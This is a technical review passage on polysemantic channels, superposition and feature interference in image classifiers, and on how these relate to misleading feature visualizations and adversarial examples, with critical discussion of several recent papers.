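A score of 1 means that the channel's strongest responses coincide exactly with the concept, and 0 means that they never overlap.

Suppose a channel's marked regions have an area of 100, of which 55 lies on cat faces and 45 on car fronts. Cat faces cover 80 in total and car fronts cover 90. The IoU is 55 / 125 = 0.44 for cat faces and 45 / 145 = 0.31 for car fronts. Without its responses to cars, the channel would score 55 / 80 = 0.69 for cat faces. The car responses therefore make the channel look like a mediocre cat detector, and anyone who keeps only the best label will miss that it also responds to cars.

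Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, likewise note that the method is not designed for units that match several concepts. It also can't find concepts that the segmentation model doesn't recognize.

Still, some of its labels correspond to features the network uses. In the scene classifier, units in later layers matched planes, heads and fur. Setting a single "snow" unit to zero lowered accuracy on the "ski resort" class by 9–10%.

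A more flexible option is to give a language model the images that excite a channel, or descriptions of them, and have it write a caption. Researchers can then score the caption by how well it predicts when the channel is active. If the channel responds to both cats and cars but the model is given only 50 images of cats, the caption will leave out the cars, however good the model is.

A high score can also be misleading. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that a network may not use a feature even if words describe it well. They also cite an experiment on sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few learned directions. Autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

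Automatic names also depend on the model that chooses them. Gupta and Kumar used CLIP to match groups of image patches to 1,602 phrases and measured how much better the best phrase matched than the second best. When they repeated this for 200 channels with a different text encoder, the two sets of scores correlated at only about 0.21.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Channel 55 of mixed4e is probably the best-known polysemantic unit in an image network. *Feature Visualization* applied the diversity term to it and produced images of cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) lists cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars among the things it responds to. It is a real counterpart to the invented channel in the earlier example, which led the network to label a cat a "car".

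Olah and colleagues argue that the unit isn't responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share. The visualizations show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which look like separate things. This is decent evidence, though people could have missed a shared property.

A unit can respond to varied images that share a single meaning. One unit in mixed5a responds to several kinds of balls that look quite different, and some dog-head units respond to heads facing either left or right. Olah and colleagues call such units multifaceted, and reserve "polysemantic" for those whose inputs are unrelated. The distinction is a matter of judgment, since cat faces and cat legs could count as two meanings or as two parts of one.

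Polysemantic units make it much harder to trace an error back through several layers. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, and the weight alone isn't enough to determine which of them mattered for the photograph.

It's easier to show that a channel is polysemantic than to show that it isn't. *Curve Detectors*, another Distill article, reports that visualizations of certain early units kept showing curves even with the diversity term. The article treats this as strong evidence against these units responding about equally to different kinds of things. A weaker response to something else could still go undetected, and Olah and colleagues concede that they can't fully rule one out even for curve detectors.

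### Whether the generated images can be trusted

If a visualization explains a channel, it should help people predict the channel's responses to new photographs. But *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments by Gale, Borowski, Zimmermann and their co-workers that found people often struggle to make sense of visualizations.

Geirhos and colleagues then asked whether a visualization could be completely wrong. They built a small circuit of six units into InceptionV1 to make a unit that detects feathers look like a doughnut detector:

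- The first three units are the original feather detector, a doughnut detector and a classifier that outputs 1 for natural photographs and 0 for synthetic images.
- Two middle units pass on the feather signal and the doughnut signal. The classifier's output, multiplied by a large constant, pushes one of them below zero, so that its ReLU blocks the signal. Photographs let only the feather signal through, and synthetic images let only the doughnut signal through.
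- The last unit receives whatever gets through.

The last unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a doughnut because optimization starts from noise and passes only through synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues produced misleading visualizations like this for every unit in the last layer, and could even make them show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

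A second trick, which needs no classifier, relies on the fact that visualizations usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay inactive until the activation exceeds its natural range. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this made all 512 visualizations nearly identical without changing accuracy.

Geirhos and colleagues present these circuits, which would not arise in a network by accident, as a proof of concept. Their check of an unmodified InceptionV1 matters more for tracing ordinary errors. They took visualizations of the class units in the last layer and measured which units they activated in earlier layers. If a visualization of "cat" shows what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is the value for two photographs of the same class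 and 0 is the value for photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

Some of the mismatch is harmless, because a visualization can have strange colours and textures and still show the right object. Geirhos and colleagues accept this for early layers but argue that there should be no mismatch in layers for object parts. The check covered only class units, so a visualization of a channel in the middle of the network might do better or worse.

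They also proved a general limit. A perfect visualization gives the input with a unit's highest activation and, if one also minimizes, the input with its lowest. Without further knowledge of the unit, no method of prediction based on these two points can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint:

guaranteed error = (highest activation − lowest activation) / 2

For any unit in a neural network, another possible unit has the same most and least activating images but responds very differently to images in between. Those two images are therefore not enough to guarantee a correct prediction, even of whether a new image's activation will be nearer the top or the bottom of the unit's range. This theorem concerns the worst case, so visualizations may still be informative about the units that training produces, but it shows that the evidence for this must come from something other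 than the visualizations.

Before this criticism, Olah and colleagues argued in 2020 that feature visualization establishes a causal link, because everything in the image is there to make the unit respond. They paired it with photographs, which show how the unit behaves in practice and may reveal a second kind of input that it responds to. They considered the two together "already quite a strong argument".

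The causal claim is correct even for the doctored network, because a doughnut does excite the false unit, though only in images that don't look like photographs. It doesn't establish whether the same cause operates in natural pictures, and photographs are the right way to check that. Geirhos and colleagues largely agree. They call feature visualization useful for exploring a network but not for confirming an explanation, and recommend always combining it with other methods, including photographs. They add that someone with access to a network can also manipulate its top photographs.

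In a trace, a visualization is therefore a good source of guesses about what a channel responds to. If channel 55 contributed to an error and its visualizations include a car, the next step is to check whether real photographs of car fronts activate it about as strongly as the misclassified photograph did.

### How common polysemantic channels are

There is no agreed count of polysemantic channels. After thousands of hours studying individual units, Olah and colleagues believe that the typical unit in InceptionV1 (or in some cases a direction) is understandable, but they give no percentage. Any count also depends heavily on the definition. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a unit in a language model as polysemantic if it is among the top 30% for more than one class. In a set of positive and negative film reviews, the two classes shared over 60% of their top units. Two random selections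 would share 30%, and a unit that responds to film reviews in general would be in both lists without having two meanings.

Gupta and Kumar proposed a more careful measure for image networks, the Polysemanticity Index (PSI). For each channel, they took the 50 image patches that excite it most, represented each patch with CLIP, and sorted the patches into two to five groups. They then calculated three scores:

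- *S* measures how well separated the groups are. For each patch, it is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is the average distance to patches in its own group and *b* the average distance to the nearest other group.
- *Q* measures how closely the groups match the class labels of the images.
- *D* measures how clearly each group has a name, as the gap between its best and second-best matching phrase.

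They compared each score with its value on randomized data and converted it to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means chance. The index is the product of the three scores, so it is about 0.125 for a channel with no structure and high only if all three are high.

Gupta and Kumar applied the index to the last two blocks of a ResNet-50, layer3 and layer4. The median channel in layer4 scored higher than three quarters of the channels in layer3. High-scoring channels in layer3 tended to respond to textures and simple patterns, while those in layer4 responded to things like dog faces, car wheels and bird wings. In channel 1680 of layer4, the top patches split 54 to 46 between upright, column-like structures and foliage. Most of the high-scoring channels in layer4 had two or three groups.

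This fits the view that polysemanticity increases with depth, but two blocks of one network are weak evidence, and the index is biased toward later layers. *Q* is higher when groups match classes, and later layers match classes more closely anyway. A dog-face channel whose patches divide by breed could have a high *Q* with only one meaning. *D* doesn't reliably prevent this, since its formula doesn't require any two groups to have different names. In the one such channel that Gupta and Kumar show, *D* was low and kept the index down.

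On the index, a layer4 channel outscored a randomized one about 98.7% of the time, but this tests the index against noise, not against channels with a single meaning. The randomization behind *S* is also odd because it rotates all the patches together in CLIP's space. This leaves every distance between them unchanged, so as described it can't remove any groups.

The rankings are not very stable either. The ranking based on the top 40 patches had a correlation of only about 0.42 with the original ranking based on the top 50, even though the 50 included all 40. Gupta and Kumar also acknowledge that relying on the top patches can miss a meaning that appears only at moderate activations.

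They also tested whether the groups reflect what a channel responds to. In images that excited one of ten high-scoring channels, they replaced the patch that produced the strongest response. A patch from the same group raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the channel's usual range. A patch from the channel's other group or a random patch lowered it significantly. Gupta and Kumar read this as proof that the groups are real. But if a channel responds to both columns and foliage, replacing a column with foliage should keep the activation high. The drop could mean that the pasted patch clashed with its surroundings, or that the second group excites the channel less than the first, so the experiment doesn't clearly show two meanings of similar strength.

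### Why a channel has several meanings

Superposition is one possible explanation for polysemanticity, the observation that a single channel responds to several things, though people often treat the two as the same. A layer that represents more features than it has dimensions will probably use some channels for several of them.

A network can still use such channels. In an example from Black and colleagues, one unit responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. When both respond, a later unit can detect a car wheel, the only object they share. Later units for the other objects receive only part of the input they need and stay below their thresholds.

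The best-known evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 comes from Olah and colleagues. The layer mixed4c contains a car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no pure car detector. Instead, the network spreads the car feature over several channels that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues think this frees channels for other uses and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

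The spread of a car feature over dog channels is good evidence that the network mixes features it had already separated. It does not show superposition in the strict sense, because the number of features in the layer is unknown. A layer with enough channels for all its features could also spread them this way.

Features may simply not line up with channels. Shi and colleagues show that turning a set of separate feature directions by 45 degrees makes every unit polysemantic while the directions stay at right angles. For example, suppose two channels both have an activation of 2 on an empty background. A cat raises both by 1, and a car raises the first by 1 but lowers the second by 1:

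| Picture | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 2 | 2 |
| Cat | 3 | 3 |
| Car | 3 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 4 | 2 |

Channel 1 responds equally to cats and cars, but the next layer can still recover both features exactly. Half the sum of the two channels' changes measures the cat, and half their difference measures the car. When the picture contains both a cat and a car, the changes are 2 and 0, which gives 1 for each feature. Shi and colleagues don't count this as superposition, however polysemantic the channels are.

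Features seem to line up with single channels to some extent, perhaps because the ReLU acts on each channel separately. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions in a layer often look meaningful, but less often than single channels do. This difference would be hard to explain if features pointed in arbitrary directions.

Chance could produce shared channels even when a network has enough channels for every feature. A network starts training with random weights, so some channels respond slightly to two unrelated things from the beginning, and training may strengthen both responses. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* credits this explanation to Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found that the starting weights can cause polysemanticity even in a network with enough capacity. For example, suppose that each of 100 features ends up in whichever of 1,000 channels responds to it most at the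 start. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending up in the same channel, so about five pairs will share one even though about 900 channels remain unused.

Last, the channel may have only one meaning that people fail to see. Dogs and spoons seem unrelated until someone notices the furry texture. A cat's face and the front of a car both have two round, shiny spots side by side, and a detector for that pattern would respond to both. Research on language models has a similar problem. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that measures of polysemanticity do not check whether the inputs share a word. A unit that responds to river banks and savings banks may just be responding to the word "bank".

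### Telling the causes apart

A missed similarity is the easiest of these to test. One can draw two shiny spots on a plain background and see whether the channel responds, or cover a cat's eyes or a car's headlights and see whether the response disappears. If channel 55 responded to whiskers and furry legs without any eyes, that would be evidence against the shared pattern.

Another test is to trace the channel one layer back. If cats and cars excite it through the same earlier channels, it probably responds to a property they share, but if they excite it through different ones, it probably combines separate detectors. The overlap can also be partial, as in the channel for "digital clock" and "cauliflower" that Hesse and colleagues traced.

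If the meanings are separate, the next step is to estimate each feature's direction in the whole layer and measure the angle between the directions. If they are at right angles, the features are just not aligned with the channels, and adding a car to the picture doesn't change the reading of the cat feature. If the directions overlap, adding a car will change a simple reading of the cat feature. Pictures with both objects are therefore more informative than pictures with only one.

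Overlap still doesn't distinguish superposition from chance. That requires knowing whether the layer has more features than dimensions, and Shi and colleagues point out that a trained network's features are usually unknown. Training the same network many times from different starting weights could help. If chance is the cause, the pairs of features that share a channel should change from run to run, and the shared channel should already respond slightly to both before training. If superposition is the cause, sharing should decrease as the layer gets wider, and features that rarely appear together should share channels more often. Both causes can also act together, since a layer with more features than dimensions must have some shared channels, and which features share them may depend on chance.

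For a misclassified photograph, the angle between the cat and car directions matters most. If they are at right angles, channel 55 can have a large attribution without causing any confusion, because the network can use the other channels in the layer to tell cats from cars. The network can confuse the two when the directions overlap. With the two units from Black and colleagues' example, a picture of a cat's ear next to a dog's nose could activate the same later unit as a car wheel.

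## How shared directions can produce a wrong class

If the directions of two features overlap, a later layer that detects one feature also responds partly to the other. The strength of this extra response depends on the angle between the directions, so one can work out when the overlap can change the class.

### Reading one feature among many

Suppose a layer represents each feature as a direction of length 1. Its activation vector is then the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is. To read a feature, a later layer measures how far the activation vector extends along that feature's direction. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the result as:

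readout of feature *j* = activation of *j* + sum over the other features *i* of [activation of *i* × overlap of *i* with *j*]

The overlap is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The activation of *j* is the correct value, and anything the sum adds to it is interference. The sum is zero if all the directions are at right angles, but a layer with 512 dimensions can have at most 512 such directions.

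A later unit usually adds a constant, called a bias, to its readout and then applies a ReLU. A negative bias works as a threshold because the ReLU outputs zero unless the readout is larger than the bias's magnitude.

### Five features in two dimensions

Take five directions in a plane, 72° apart, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Each feature has an overlap of 0.309 with its two neighbours and −0.809 with the two features beyond them. Let the bias be −0.4, and call the features, in order around the circle, fur, beak, wheel, leaf and water. These names are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any five directions arranged like this:

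| | Fur | Beak | Wheel | Leaf | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only fur active: readout | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| After bias and ReLU | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur and wheel active: readout | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| After bias and ReLU | 0 | 0.218 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only fur is active, the bias suppresses the false readouts of 0.309 for beak and water, and the network correctly detects fur. When fur and wheel are both active, each adds 0.309 to the readout for beak, giving 0.618, or 0.218 after the bias. Fur and wheel also reduce each other's readouts by 0.809, to 0.191, and the bias suppresses both. In a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle, the network therefore detects only a beak, which the photograph doesn't contain. If "hen" has a weight of 1 for beak and "dog" a weight of 1 for fur, the network predicts "hen" by a logit margin of 0.218.

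The fur and wheel directions add up to exactly 0.618 times the beak direction, so a picture with both fur and a wheel produces the same activations in this layer as a picture with only a faint beak. A later layer that receives only these two activations gives the same output for both pictures, so no other bias would fix the error.

The outcome depends on which features are active together. Fur and beak are neighbours, so when both are active, each raises the other's readout to 1.309, and the network detects both. A single feature can also cause a false reading if its activation exceeds about 1.29, which pushes its neighbours' readouts past the threshold.

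The overlaps are unusually large because the example has only two dimensions. In a layer with 512 dimensions, random directions typically overlap by only about 0.04, positive or negative. Reaching the threshold of 0.4 would take about nine features with an activation of 1 if their overlaps all had the same sign, or about 80 if the signs were random. Interference in a real layer is therefore more likely to come from many small overlaps, or from a few features whose directions are closer than random directions would be.

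### Why sparse features rarely collide

A network can arrive at the pentagon by itself. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to squeeze a list of feature values into fewer hidden dimensions and then recover the list:

hidden vector = *W* × feature values

recovered values = ReLU(*W*ᵀ × hidden vector + bias)

Each column of *W* is one feature's direction, and multiplying by *W*ᵀ reads out every feature along its own direction, as in the readout equation. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimized the squared difference between the original and recovered values, with more weight on the more important features.

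With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on their sparsity. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. It also learned a small negative bias to cut off the false readings, and adjusted the lengths of the directions to compensate for the bias.

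The ReLU can make it worthwhile to represent more features than there are dimensions. When only one feature is active, the ReLU sets negative false readings to zero, so they add no error. A negative bias lets it remove small positive ones too. Without the ReLU, every overlap adds to the error, and Elhage and colleagues show that representing the extra features is never worthwhile.

Inputs with several active features can still cause errors, but they are rare if the features are sparse. If five independent features are each active 5% of the time, about 20% of inputs contain exactly one of them. Only about 1% contain exactly two that are not neighbours, the combination that produced the false beak. If each feature were active half of the time, that share would be about 16%. Training reduces the average error, and representing three more features can lower that average even if it causes a bad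 mistake on 1% of inputs.

Features in photographs don't occur independently, and the directions in the toy model depended on which features appeared together. Correlated features ended up at right angles or, where there was no room for that, side by side. Features that never appeared together tended to point in opposite directions. A larger model had ten dimensions and two sets of ten features, and the features in each set always appeared together. The directions within each set were nearly at right angles. If image networks behave similarly, features that often appear together, such as fur and ears, shouldn't interfere much with each other, and errors from interference should be most common in pictures that combine features that didn't appear together in the training data.

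Elhage and colleagues warn that some of this geometry may be specific to the toy model. *W* also performs an easier task than a layer in an image classifier does, because the features are known in advance and the network only has to copy them.

In a convolutional network, sparsity applies to one position at a time. A dog on the left and a bicycle on the right activate different positions, so their features don't mix until average pooling adds the positions together. The pooled vector is less sparse than any vector that went into it, so the last step before the class scores seems a likely place for interference.

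Overlap between directions may also be useful. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) distinguish incidental interference, where unrelated features share dimensions to save space, from structural interference, where the sharing represents a real relationship. The days of the week are one example of structural interference, since a network may need to represent that Monday lies between Sunday and Tuesday. The directions for "cat" and "dog" may overlap because cats and dogs look alike. A network that confuses the two may be responding to this real resemblance, which adding dimensions would not remove.

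### Three routes to an error

The empty pasture that a network labels "ox", the channel that responds to both cats and cars, and the false beak are different kinds of failure, but each can appear in a trace as a feature with a large attribution to the wrong class.

With a spurious correlation, the network detects the pasture correctly, but the feature's weight towards "ox" is wrong. A shared channel also responds to something that is really in the image, but its response counts as evidence of the wrong thing in a later unit. For example, when channel 55 responds to a cat's face, the response counts as evidence of a car.

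With interference, the network detects something that is not in the picture at all. Each route predicts something different:

| | Spurious correlation | Shared channel | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the detected feature in the picture? | Yes | One of the channel's meanings is | No |
| Simplest picture that reproduces the error | An empty pasture | A cat alone | A dog and a bicycle together |
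| What should prevent the error | Training photographs of oxen elsewhere and of pastures without oxen | Later weights that also use the layer's other channels | More dimensions, or removing the dog or the bicycle |

Superposition creates false activations, but it does not create correlations in the data. If every feature had its own dimension, the false beak would disappear, but an empty pasture would still count towards "ox". Correlations in the data can also affect which directions overlap, as they did in the toy model.

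The routes can also combine. A network might detect a pasture that isn't there, because of interference, and then count it towards "ox" because of a spurious correlation. Preventing either fault would correct the answer, so such an error has no single cause. A shared channel can also be hard to distinguish from interference, because two meanings that share a channel may have overlapping directions, in which case a cat alone will produce a faint reading of "car".

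### Attacks built from overlaps

Nearly all the evidence that overlapping directions cause misclassifications comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, often invisibly, to make a network misclassify them. A common way to find them is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that increases the network's error while keeping the total change within a set limit.

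Superposition lets an attacker raise a target feature's readout by making small changes to many other features. Suppose 100 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with the target feature. Raising one of them by 0.05 adds only 0.005 to the target's readout, but raising all 100 by that amount adds 0.5. The combined change has a length of 0.5 (the square root of the sum of squares), so it works as well as raising the target feature itself by 0.5, even though the target's own input stays the same.

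Elhage and colleagues tested this in their toy model by changing inputs by up to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They are nonetheless "hesitant to speculate" about how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

Stevinson and colleagues set up a task in which each input contains some evidence for every class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. A network with no ReLU has to pass this evidence through a bottleneck with fewer dimensions than there are classes. The correct class can be recalculated after any change to the input, so an attack counts as successful only if the network's answer changes and the correct class doesn't.

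For this network, the most effective change of a given size is:

change to the input ∝ *W*ₑᵀ × (direction of the wrong class − direction of the right class)

*W*ₑ is the matrix that maps the input into the bottleneck. The formula changes each piece of evidence according to how well its direction lines up with the path from the right class to the wrong one. If the directions overlap, it also changes evidence for classes unrelated to either.

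PGD found nearly the same changes as the formula. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions, it was about zero.

These figures are unsurprising, because the formula is the gradient of the logit margin, which is the same everywhere in a network without ReLUs, and PGD follows gradients. The agreement between the two confirms that the overlaps determine the attack in this network, but any other linear network would also be vulnerable to an attack along its gradient.

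Removing the superposition is a better test. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the bottleneck as many dimensions as there were classes, none of the 1,000 attacks they tried at each attack size succeeded. When they kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, the network became steadily easier to fool. They also kept one class's direction at right angles to the rest, and attacks between the other classes then did not change the evidence for that class. In this task, at least, superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, though they do not claim that it is necessary.

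Attacks often transfer, meaning that a change designed to fool one network also fools another. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points and varied how the evidence for different classes occurred together. When the evidence for each class occurred independently, the arrangement of directions varied from network to network and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence for certain classes came in pairs, 33% of attacks transferred. When the classes formed a ring and neighbouring classes tended to be active together, the networks all learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred. Rotating the whole arrangement doesn't change the overlaps, which depend only on the angles between directions.

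Networks trained on similar data can develop similar overlaps between features. When dozens of classifiers make the same natural error, the cause could therefore be interference rather than the data.

### From the synthetic task to image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, each with a bottleneck just before the final layer, on four collections of small photographs. For each successful attack, they measured how much the change to the picture raised or lowered each class's logit, and compared this with how much that class's direction overlapped with the path from the right class to the wrong one. They excluded the right and wrong classes because an attack affects those by design. In one example, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the logit for "ship".

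The tightest bottleneck had one dimension for every five classes, and the widest had one for each class:

| Photographs | Correlation, tightest bottleneck | Correlation, widest bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| STL-10 (10 classes) | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.52 | 0.33 |

The pattern fits the theory, but the high correlations partly follow from the setup. A small change to a picture shifts each logit by roughly the dot product of the class's direction and the shift in the bottleneck vector. The correlation therefore mostly measures whether the attack moved that vector straight from the right class towards the wrong one, and a two-dimensional bottleneck leaves few other directions to move in. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions also reduced the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 58.7%, compared with 89.3%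 for the widest bottleneck.

Ordinary networks don't have a bottleneck this tight, but strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, can have a similar effect. In a transformer with 384 dimensions and no added bottleneck, as weight decay increased, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between class overlaps and how attacks affected the other classes rose from 0.14 to 0.79. With the lightest weight decay, the overlaps accounted for only about 2% of the variation in those effects.

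These tests all concern class directions in the final layer. A ResNet-18 uses 512 numbers to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes, so some of its class directions have to overlap. InceptionV1 has 1,024 pooled channels, enough for all 1,000 directions to avoid overlapping. These counts don't show how much the intermediate features overlap, and Stevinson and colleagues leave those features largely to future work because nobody has a list of them.

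### Whether robust networks have less superposition

If superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks, making a network more robust might reduce its superposition. The usual way to make a network more robust is adversarial training, which trains it on attacked inputs with their correct labels.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and vulnerability to attack in both directions, using toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They first varied the sparsity to change the amount of superposition, and models with more features per dimension were generally easier to attack. When they then trained the same kinds of models on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, the models had fewer features per dimension. In one ordinary model they examined, features overlapped about twice as much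 on average as in its robust counterpart.

Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs, which makes the models harder to compare. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should, if anything, make a model look more robust, so the true effect of superposition may be larger. The adversarially trained models are a useful check because their amount of superposition changes while the data stay the same. Two results don't fit the rule that more superposition means more vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, and the robust models were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict, so the arrangement of the directions seems to matter as well as their number.

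In a real network, Gorton and Lewis could test only how robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition directly. They took versions of ResNet18 adversarially trained on ImageNet at different strengths and trained sparse autoencoders on their activations. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reproduced the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation.

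If a robust network's activations vary along fewer dimensions than a standard network's, an autoencoder will reconstruct them more easily, even if the features overlap just as much. Stevinson and colleagues' results with weight decay suggest that interference can even increase when the number of dimensions falls.

The description of the network also leaves some doubt about which one the results describe. Gorton and Lewis give the widths of its four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, which fit a ResNet-50 or one of its larger relatives. The stages of a standard ResNet-18 have 64, 128, 256 and 512. This may only be a slip in the text.

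At the last stage, clean images activated 126 of the autoencoder's directions on average, and images attacked with PGD activated 351. We would expect this increase if attacks work by activating many features slightly. But an autoencoder may also need more directions to reconstruct any activations unlike those it was trained on, so the increase doesn't have to come from interference.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reached a different conclusion with another measure. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted how many features a layer effectively uses:

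effective features = *e* to the power of *H*, where *H* = −sum over features of (*p* × ln *p*)

Here *p* is a feature's share of the autoencoder's total activation. If four features each have a quarter of the total, the count is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the count is about 1.2. Dividing the count by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. A value above 1 means that features have to share dimensions.

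Adversarial training sometimes lowered the number of effective features and sometimes raised it. On small images of digits and clothing, networks that distinguished only two classes used up to twice as many effective features after adversarial training, while those with ten classes used up to 60% fewer. Narrow networks tended to lose features and wide ones to gain them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, but the number in the later layers grew up to fourfold. When Bereska and colleagues made the network a quarter as wide, the growth in the later layers disappeared.

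This contradicts any general claim that robust networks have less superposition, but it doesn't necessarily contradict the ResNet18 result. Gorton and Lewis used ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes require much more of a small network's capacity than the ten in CIFAR-10. Bereska and colleagues would expect adversarial training to reduce the number of features in that setting. Running both measures on the same networks would be the obvious way to settle the question.

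The abstract of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* says that the findings contradict the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability, which seems too strong. A network could gain features and still become more robust if training rearranged their directions so that the remaining overlaps did less harm. A fourfold increase in effective features also need not involve any sharing if the layer started with far fewer of them than neurons. Bereska and colleagues leave the causal question open in the main text. Still, their results make it risky to use robustness as a stand-in for low superposition when choosing a network to trace.

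### Fragile patterns in the data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives an older explanation of adversarial examples that does not mention superposition. It attributes them to non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that predict the class well but that a tiny change to the picture can disrupt. People can't make sense of these patterns, so a change that looks like noise to them may contain what the network has learned to treat as good evidence for a cat.

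The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" trained networks on pictures with apparently wrong labels. Suppose someone slightly alters a photograph of a dog so that a network classifies it as a cat, and then labels it "cat". A person still sees a dog. A new network trained only on pictures like this still learned to classify ordinary photographs. The alterations must have contained patterns that are really associated with cats, not just quirks of the first network.

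This is hard to explain if interference is purely an accident of one network. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the attacks contain interfering combinations of useful features, from which the new network can learn. That explanation might hold if both networks have similar overlaps, as in the transfer experiment, but Gorton and Lewis don't test it.

The two explanations are compatible as long as neither is taken to cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues explain why a fragile pattern is worth learning, while superposition concerns how a network stores what it has learned. A fragile pattern can have its own direction and still be easy to disturb. Such a pattern is more like the pasture than the false beak, because the network detects something that is in the image and goes with the class in the training data. Unlike the pasture, however, a fragile pattern may still predict the class in new photographs,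 as long as nobody interferes with it.

Other work also points to a mixture of causes. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes fragile patterns entangled with robust features from dataset artefacts that are independent of those features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some attacks exploit blind spots in one network's weights rather than predictive patterns. It calls these attacks "adversarial bugs", and interference could produce some of them.

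The two explanations imply different outcomes for a network without superposition, meaning one with a separate dimension for every feature. It would still be vulnerable if fragile patterns are the main cause, but mostly safe if interference is. Stevinson and colleagues' uncompressed network was completely safe, but their synthetic data contained no fragile patterns for it to learn, so that result doesn't show which is the main cause.

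### Errors on unaltered pictures

Adversarial examples show that interference can change a network's answer, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary photographs, because the attacker chooses the combination of features. In the earlier example, raising 100 features by 0.05 each added 0.5 to the target's readout because every contribution had the same sign. If the signs were random, the typical total would be about 0.05. Feature combinations in ordinary photographs aren't random, but no one chose them to make the signs match, and training has already reduced the interference from common combinations.

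Well-known cases outside this literature also tend to involve edited pictures. In one, a network labels a photograph of a whale "shark" after someone pastes in a baseball.

Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, looked for a link between shared neurons and errors that occur without any attack. They gave CLIP 500 synthetic pictures of coloured shapes with 16 possible features: five shapes, six colours and five positions. For each of 24,576 neurons, they took the 30 pictures that activated it most and counted how often each feature appeared. One neuron in the 16th block, for example, responded to circles, squares and pink.

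Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues then scored each pair of features on how much the 1,000 most selective neurons shared them, and checked how often CLIP's representation of a picture was closer to the average for the wrong feature. Pairs with higher scores tended to have more errors, but they describe the correlation as weak and in need of further investigation.

As described, however, their score measures how much the selective neurons respond to the two features overall, whether or not the same neurons respond to both. For each neuron, it adds the two features' shares of the total response, and then it sums over all the neurons. Suppose one neuron responds only to red and another only to squares. The score for red and square is 1 + 1 = 2. If both neurons respond equally to red and squares, each contributes 0.5 + 0.5, and the score is again 2. The correlation is therefore hardly evidence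 about entanglement. Even a proper measure of shared neurons would show polysemanticity and not necessarily superposition, which is the term Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues use.

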